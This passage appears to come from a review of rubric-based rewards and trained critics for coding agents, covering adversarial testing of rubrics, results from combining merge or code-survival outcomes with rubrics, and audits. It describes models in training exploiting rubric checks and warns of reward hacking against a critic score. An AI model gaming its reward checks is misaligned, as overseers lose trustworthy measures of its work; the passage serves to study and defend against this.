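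A single round of trying to cheat a rubric, like the one before FrontierCode's launch, probably isn't enough testing if the rubric will be used as a reward. A model in training makes far more attempts than a task author can, and training reinforces any that succeed. Cognition used earlier versions of SWE-2 to strengthen the automatic checks over repeated rounds, and Pan and colleagues also made training tasks harder for the previous model to exploit.

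### Combining outcomes with rubrics

The critics trained by Wang and colleagues show the best measured gains from combining real outcomes with rubrics. Adding rubrics improved the critic trained on merges by 15 points and the one trained on code survival by 10.

These figures show what rubrics add to outcomes. The main comparison has no critic trained on rubrics alone, so it can't show how much the outcomes contribute. That matters to a company deciding whether to collect merge labels. If a critic trained only on rubrics did just as well, the labels would do little to help choose patches that pass tests, although they might still help predict what maintainers want.

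Wang and colleagues also warn that relying on the critic's score alone could lead to reward hacking, or miss failures that the rubrics don't cover. They recommend having people help check the results and watching for shifts in the score distribution. If scores rose steadily while audited correctness stayed flat, the agent would probably be learning to satisfy the critic without writing better code.
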